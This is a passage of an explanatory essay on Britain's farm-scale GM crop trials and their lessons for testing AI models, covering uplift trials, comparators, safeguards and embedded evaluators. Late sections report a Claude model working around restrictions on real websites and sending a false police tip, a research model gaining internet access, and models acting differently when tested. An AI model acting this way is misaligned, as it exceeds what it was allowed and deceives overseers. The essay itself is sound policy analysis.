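On the day the reanalysis appeared, the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published its own report on the trials. The members unanimously called the maize trials "an unsatisfactory, indeed invalid comparison" because of the atrazine. They thought it would be irresponsible to approve the crop on this evidence and wanted new trials lasting at least four years. According to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004), they considered it "vital that the Government permit no commercial planting" before those trials were done. They also wanted ministers to settle who would pay if GM crops contaminated a neighbour's harvest.

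The committee also wanted GM maize tested against less intensive farming, such as organic. Greenpeace welcomed this call in a statement carried in GMWatch's *Responses to the Environmental Audit Committee report* (2004). Peter Melchett of the Soil Association told Kirby that GM crops should have to match the best alternative, not the worst. The committee's chair, Peter Ainsworth, later denied asking for a higher standard for GM crops alone. He said all British farming needed a higher benchmark if the country was to stop losing wildlife.

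"Invalid" was too strong a word for the original experiment, because the researchers had set out to compare GMHT maize with existing farming practice, and most farmers then used atrazine. The committee's criticism of how ministers used the result was stronger. Ministers were deciding about a crop that farmers could not sow before 2005, and the atrazine-treated maize it had been compared with was already disappearing. Ainsworth told MPs that nobody yet knew whether GMHT maize would be better or worse for wildlife than conventional maize, and results from four triazine-free fields were hardly enough to refute him.

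New trials would also have had a drawback, because the maize's consent ran out in October 2006 and a four-year experiment starting in 2004 would have outlasted it. A smaller trial limited to the likely replacements for atrazine might have settled the main question sooner, although the original design's 60 fields per crop suggest that it could not have been very small.

The Royal Society, whose journal had published the trial results, defended them at once and pointed out that the committee was contradicting ACRE. In May it called the criticisms "misleading" and asked the committee to withdraw them, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society clashes with UK Parliamentary Committee over farm scale GM trials* (2004). Ministers complained that the MPs had not questioned the scientists who ran the trials. Ainsworth answered that they had questioned the chair of the steering committee,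 which was responsible for the design.

Neither the reanalysis nor the MPs' report seems to have changed the decision. Leaked minutes showed that a Cabinet sub-committee had made it about a month before the public announcement, and that ministers planned to "prepare the ground with key MPs". Morley said he had read the MPs' 250-page report over the weekend and found nothing his department had not already considered. In its formal reply, which reached the MPs on 28 April, the government rejected all their criticisms of the trials. The MPs' committee called this "clearly unsatisfactory" (Farmers Weekly's *Committee slams GM decision*).

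### Approval in principle

On 9 March, Margaret Beckett told the Commons that the government refused beet and oilseed rape but agreed in principle to the commercial growing of GMHT maize, subject to two conditions (Hansard).

- Farmers would have to follow the regime used in the trials, or another one that did the environment no harm. This meant amending the crop's existing European consent.
- The company holding the consent would have to monitor how herbicide use on conventional maize changed as atrazine disappeared, and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew the consent after October 2006.

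Britain could not impose the first condition alone because France had issued the consent on behalf of all the member states. British officials wrote to the French authorities the same day to ask for the change (Hansard, 2004). Meacher predicted that the other 14 EU governments would almost certainly not agree. Andrew George, an opposition MP, asked who would decide whether a different spraying regime was harmless. Beckett did not say who would decide, but replied that the aim was to allow nothing more damaging than the regime in the trials, and that several regimes without atrazine could achieve this.

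Four of the MPs who questioned Beckett raised the problem of atrazine. Ainsworth asked how four half-fields could be a valid basis for the decision. Beckett said that the reanalysis had covered about 26 fields under different kinds of management. This was true of the pooled group but did not answer the point about triazine-free fields. She also said that the scientists who did the reanalysis were independent and had not run the trials. This was wrong, and Morley told MPs in May that they were the scientists involved in the trials. The mistake mattered because Beckett was presenting the reanalysis as an outside check. It had been peer reviewed, but the trial scientists were defending their own result.

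### Science, economics and public opinion

The trials were only part of the evidence ministers had collected. In 2002 ministers had also announced a review of the science, a study of costs and benefits, and a national public debate.

The government's chief scientific adviser chaired the science review, whose 26 members reported in July 2003. They judged the risk to human health from existing GM crops to be very low and thought the crops unlikely to invade the countryside or poison wildlife. But they lacked enough information to predict the long-term effects of the herbicides used with GMHT crops, a gap the trials were meant to fill. They found no scientific case for banning all GM crops and recommended judging each crop separately.

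Several of the usual worries about GM crops applied only weakly to maize. It has no wild relatives in Britain to cross with, its stray seeds are very unlikely to survive the winter, and hardly any British farmers grew it organically. Beckett used these points to defend approving GM maize while refusing other GM crops.

The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, which studied the economics of GM crops, expected them to bring farmers some advantages, but thought that public hostility and retailers' policies would limit the gains in the short term. Better crops might offer more over the next 10 to 15 years. Beckett's opponents asked why the government should approve a controversial crop for so little benefit. She replied by asking, if nobody wanted to buy GM produce, "why do we need to ban it?"

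The public debate, *GM Nation?*, took place in the summer of 2003 under a steering board independent of the government. More than 37,000 people gave feedback through its website and more than 600 local meetings, according to UK Parliament. They were generally uneasy about GM crops, mistrusted government and multinational companies, and showed little support for growing the crops commercially in the near future. Organisers followed a smaller group more closely and found that people's concerns deepened as they learned more.

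MPs quoted figures of 85 or 90% against GM crops and accused ministers of ignoring the public. Those percentages are poor estimates of national opinion because participants chose to take part. Another Commons committee concluded that the debate had reached few people beyond those who already held views, and blamed the limits the government had placed on the debate's time and money. Beckett cited an independent evaluation that found public concern to be real but perhaps not so deep or widespread. But other surveys found deep reservations about GM food, so the debate probably reflected the direction of public opinion even if it exaggerated its strength.

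Beckett replied mainly that the body that proposed the debate had never intended "some kind of referendum" on the trials or the decisions that followed. The debate's purpose was to learn what worried people, and she said the government had responded with caution, regulation and labelling. This is a fair account of the debate's terms, but the debate was less useful because it took place in the summer, before the trial results came out in October. George complained that ministers should have gathered the evidence first and consulted people afterwards.

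### Bayer gives up

The maize, a variety called Chardon LL, belonged to Bayer CropScience, which had taken over Aventis's crop business. On 31 March, three weeks after Beckett's statement, Bayer dropped its plans to sell the variety in Britain. The company welcomed the approval but said the government had not given the details of its conditions, which would mean "yet another open-ended period of delay". It argued that after this delay the five-year-old variety would be "economically unviable" (Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004)).

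The dates support that complaint. Chardon LL still needed a place on the national seed list, and its herbicide needed approval for use on the crop. Ministers also expected to have rules for keeping GM and non-GM crops apart, and wanted the GM industry to pay for any scheme to compensate other farmers. Beckett expected no commercial planting before spring 2005. Since the consent expired in October 2006, Bayer could count on at most two seasons of sales before it had to present new evidence.

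But Bayer also had few likely customers. Brian Johnson, English Nature's GM specialist, had told Connor that GMHT maize would be better for wildlife than conventional maize even without atrazine, but that farmers would not grow it without a market, and that many supermarkets had said they would refuse meat from animals fed on GM maize. Morley defended the conditions and said the government had always left it to the market to decide whether the crop was worth growing. Bayer named only the regulatory delay, so its statement does not show how much weak demand contributed, but a stronger market would have given the company more reason to wait.

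### British policy since 2004

Morley told MPs in May 2004 that there would be no applications to grow GM crops in 2005, and perhaps none in 2006. Meacher said in the same debate that the number of GM research trials had fallen from 140 two years earlier to 42 in 2003 and one in 2004 (Hansard).

By November 2025 British farmers had not grown any GM crop commercially. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used a 2015 change in EU law to opt out of growing them. England did not opt out, and after Britain left the EU it relaxed the rules for some gene-edited crops.

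The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 covers organisms whose genetic changes could also have come about through traditional breeding. Regulations made in 2025 put its scheme into effect for plants in England that November. Before selling such a plant, a developer must get the environment secretary to confirm, on ACRE's advice, that it counts as precision-bred. Selling it as food or animal feed requires a separate authorisation, with a fuller safety assessment for some products. The developer does not have to submit the kind of environmental risk assessment that GM crops need.

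The crops in the Farm-Scale Evaluations would not qualify under England's precision-breeding rules because they carried genes from bacteria, so a company that wanted to sell them there would still have to go through the full GM procedure. But breeders can also make some plants tolerate a herbicide with a small change to one of the plant's own genes, and a crop like that could qualify. Regulators would still have to approve the herbicide for use on it, but the rules would not require anyone to study how the crop and herbicide together affected weeds and insects. ACRE proposed in 2007 to examine the wider effects of new crops however they were bred. The new rules instead give some gene-edited crops much the same freedom from environmental assessment as conventionally bred ones.

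## How far the comparison with AI testing holds

Several writers on AI governance have looked for lessons in genetic technology. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. His genetic examples come from laboratories. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily paused some experiments on recombinant DNA until they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California. Later calls for a pause on editing human embryos had much less support. Vermeer concluded that the 1970s pause worked because a small community agreed on the risks, and that a moratorium on AI research would probably fail without similar agreement.

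In 2025 Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* collected case studies from eight fields, including genome editing in medicine and agriculture. Its experts thought regulators struggle to set risk limits for a general-purpose technology in the abstract and can judge the risks better once it has a particular use. Alta Charo, a law professor who co-wrote the genome-editing study, described this approach on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025) as regulating the applications, not the technology. The AI Pulse essay *Genetically Modified Organisms* calls GM technology "a precautionary tale" for AI governance and notes that most scientists considered GM products safe while some commentators warned of planet-wide catastrophe.

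The comparison with the FSEs below draws on none of these works, but the trials are relevant to two of their conclusions. The trials are consistent with Microsoft's conclusion, since the researchers tested particular crops under particular spraying programmes. They are harder to reconcile with Vermeer's, because Britain's seed companies agreed to hold back their crops while people still disagreed about the risks. It was enough that the government and the industry accepted an experiment as the way to assess those risks.

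### Randomised trials of AI

The closest AI equivalents to the FSEs are experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without a language model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models help beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused. The study randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

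Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 0.79, which corresponds to the treatment ratio R in the field trials. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, because so few people in either group finished. It includes ratios below 0.67 and above 1.5, which the FSE team treated as important. The main result therefore does not rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chance of success.

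Other measures suggested a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. After the trial, the team added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks and estimated a roughly 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Computer-based tests had suggested a bigger effect than the realistic trial found. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Small-plot studies of GM crops had erred in the opposite direction. They made the crops look harmless, but the farm-scale trials showed that the regime used to grow them was not.

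METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run randomised trials on software developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked through 246 tasks, and chance decided for each task whether they could use AI. This resembles the split field, because each developer worked under both conditions. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) reported these results:

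| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | 19% longer | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up: 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up: 47 new developers | 4% shorter | −15% to +9% |

AI seems to have gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up, but METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change because of a problem with the comparator.

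### Compared with what?

Between 30% and 50% of the developers in the follow-up said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse. Developers expected AI to help most on the missing tasks, so the figures probably understate the gain from AI.

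The FSE scientists avoided this problem because the voluntary agreement had kept GM crops off the market. No farmer had come to depend on them, so farmers grew the conventional half of each field as they already did. This is a strong practical argument for testing a technology before general release, because researchers may struggle to find anyone willing to go without it once people have adopted it.

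Choosing a comparator is difficult even when people cooperate. To compare AI with the internet alone, Hong and colleagues had to block AI on the participants' devices and network. Like the atrazine-sprayed maize in the Farm-Scale Evaluations, that comparator was already going out of use. A company deciding whether to release another model could reasonably argue that it should be compared with the models people already have.

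Comparing each new AI model with the previous one would isolate the effect of the decision to release it, as comparing GMHT beet with conventional beet did. But it could hide a large change made in small steps. Suppose each new model raises a malicious novice's chance of success by 20% relative to the last one. No single release would reach the FSE team's threshold of 1.5, yet after five releases the chance would be about 2.5 times as high as at the start (1.2⁵). Regulators would therefore need to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous model.

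### The model and its safeguards

The FSE scientists tested each crop together with its herbicide, and the herbicide turned out to do the damage. For AI, the tools, permissions and safeguards around a model are the counterpart of the way a crop is managed. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes the similar point that many risks depend as much on a developer's procedures and controls as on the model.

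Hong and colleagues measured what novices could do with models that lacked safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. A trial of the product as sold might have found that they could do less. A regulator would want both results, since the difference between them is the effect of the safeguards.

The users' skill is also part of the regime. About 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture to it, although pictures might have helped them troubleshoot. Outside developers may build better tools around a model months after its release. One of the trial's researchers warned in a personal post for METR (2026) that, for both reasons, trials may underestimate what a model can do in the world. The FSEs had the same weakness, since farmers might have sprayed differently after a few years' experience.

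Britain's refusal of GM beet and oilseed rape applied only to "the management regime tested". A regulator could similarly approve an AI model for use with specified safeguards. A company running the model on its own servers could comply more easily than thousands of farmers following a spraying programme, and inspectors would have fewer places to check. The condition would offer little protection if anyone could download the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because users could then remove the safeguards.

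### Who can hold a model back

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. American drug regulation works this way, and the European rules on GM beet and oilseed rape worked in roughly the same way. But GM maize already had consent, so only the industry's promise kept it off the British market.

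AI companies have promised to let outsiders evaluate their systems, which is a weaker commitment than the seed companies' promise not to sell. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) cites the company's own commitment to stronger outside assessment and a White House accord under which companies pledged to work with external evaluators.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). But a GM crop stayed off the market until regulators approved it, whereas a general-purpose model can go on sale without the Commission's approval. The Commission has to find a reason to act, and by then people may be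 relying on the model.

An AI company would also lose more by waiting. The seed companies made their promise together, for one country, at a time when supermarkets were turning against GM food. An AI company that waited alone for four years would lose its customers to rivals, some of them abroad. Vermeer thought international competition might be the greatest source of risk from AI development.

### Who runs the tests and who publishes

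In the FSEs, the seed companies supplied the crops but had no control over what the scientists published. Outside evaluators of AI now get much more access to the product than they used to, but the developer sets the terms. Anthropic has given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require redactions.

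METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose the removal, which it did.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.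 In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Because the trial scientists had published enough detail, critics could count the triazine-free fields and challenge the forecast for maize without atrazine. MPs then used that count to question the minister. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning in this way where a company has redacted the evidence. AI companies do have a better excuse for secrecy than seed firms would have had, since competitors would learn nothing from a count of weeds.

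Publication alone would not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. The FSE results went to ministers, who had to answer for their decision in Parliament, whereas an AI evaluator's findings go first to the company that wants to release the model.

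### When the test is already a release

The FSEs themselves released GM plants, some grown from impure seed, and left living oilseed rape seed in the soil. AI tests can also affect the outside world.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that one version had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site in July. The police marked the tip as spam and later objected that it had taken two months to detect and report. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet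 access for all its internal evaluations.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now runs its frontier training without a live internet connection.

Isolating a test from the outside world makes it safer but less like real use. The FSE team chose realism, and could do so because a stray oilseed rape plant does limited harm. Testers can't assume the same of a very capable AI model, so they may have to start in a sealed environment and add access in stages. The early results will then be less informative about how the model behaves outside.

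Companies also use models themselves before selling them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) expected developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model shortly before its public release could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. An AI version of the FSEs would therefore have to begin before internal use.

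### Harms that a field trial would miss

The FSE scientists knew what to count, because they expected a gradual loss of weeds and insects that would be visible within a season and mostly confined to the field. By contrast, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI suits approval regulation, partly because regulators would find the product hard to define, could not put probabilities on some of the harms, and might face harms that spread from one place to others.

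Rare disasters are particularly hard to test for. If an event does not happen in n independent trials, its true probability per trial could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After sixty fields without an accident, the risk could still be 5% per field. Ruling out a risk of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an accident. AI developers can run a model that many times far more cheaply than anyone can sow fields, but repeated runs of one model on similar tasks are not independent and may all miss the same unusual situation.

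Some mistakes in releasing an AI model would also be permanent. A farmer can stop growing GMHT beet, and the weeds had largely recovered within two years of the trial crop. Although a company can withdraw a model from its own servers, nobody can recall downloaded weights or a dangerous skill that a user has learned. Stix and colleagues looked to the rules on pesticides, chemicals and biological agents for precedents, because harm from those products can also spread quickly and be hard to reverse.

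A beet variety has one use, while a general-purpose model has too many uses to list, let alone test. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a plant cannot do.

### Fifteen doublings

The FSEs took 54 months from the start of the contract in April 1999 to the first main results in October 2003. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by METR in November 2026, reported that AI "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly in software. At that rate, the horizon would double 15 times in 54 months, growing by a factor of 32,768. If a model could do one-hour tasks at the start of a trial of that length, its successors could do tasks of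 about 16 working years by the end.

The trend may not last that long, but a much shorter trial has the same problem. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running, and its results appeared six months after the last session, when people were already using better models. Chardon LL had aged too, and Bayer cited its age when it dropped the maize, but a five-year-old maize variety has much the same effect on a field as a new one.

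One reply is that a trial can test a class of uses instead of a single model. The researcher writing for METR proposed large randomised trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with quicker benchmark tests in between. The trials would show how well the benchmarks predict what people can do in practice. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up, but adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are in place.

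The FSEs partly support this reply. Their findings could extend to conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crops, because any herbicide that kills late weeds will leave less weed seed.

For AI, findings of harm should carry over to later models better than findings of safety. If a model gives novices dangerous help, a more capable one with the same safeguards probably will too, but it may also give a lot of help where its predecessor gave little. Even with a trial every six months, time horizons would roughly triple between trials at METR's rate, so researchers would need to renew a reassuring result each time. The baseline measures what novices can do without AI, so it should last longer, as long as researchers can still find people willing to work without AI.

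The proposal also depends on being able to undo a release. The researcher limited it to cases where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. For models with downloadable weights, or for harms too serious to risk for even a few months, the trial would have to come before the release, as it did for the GM crops.
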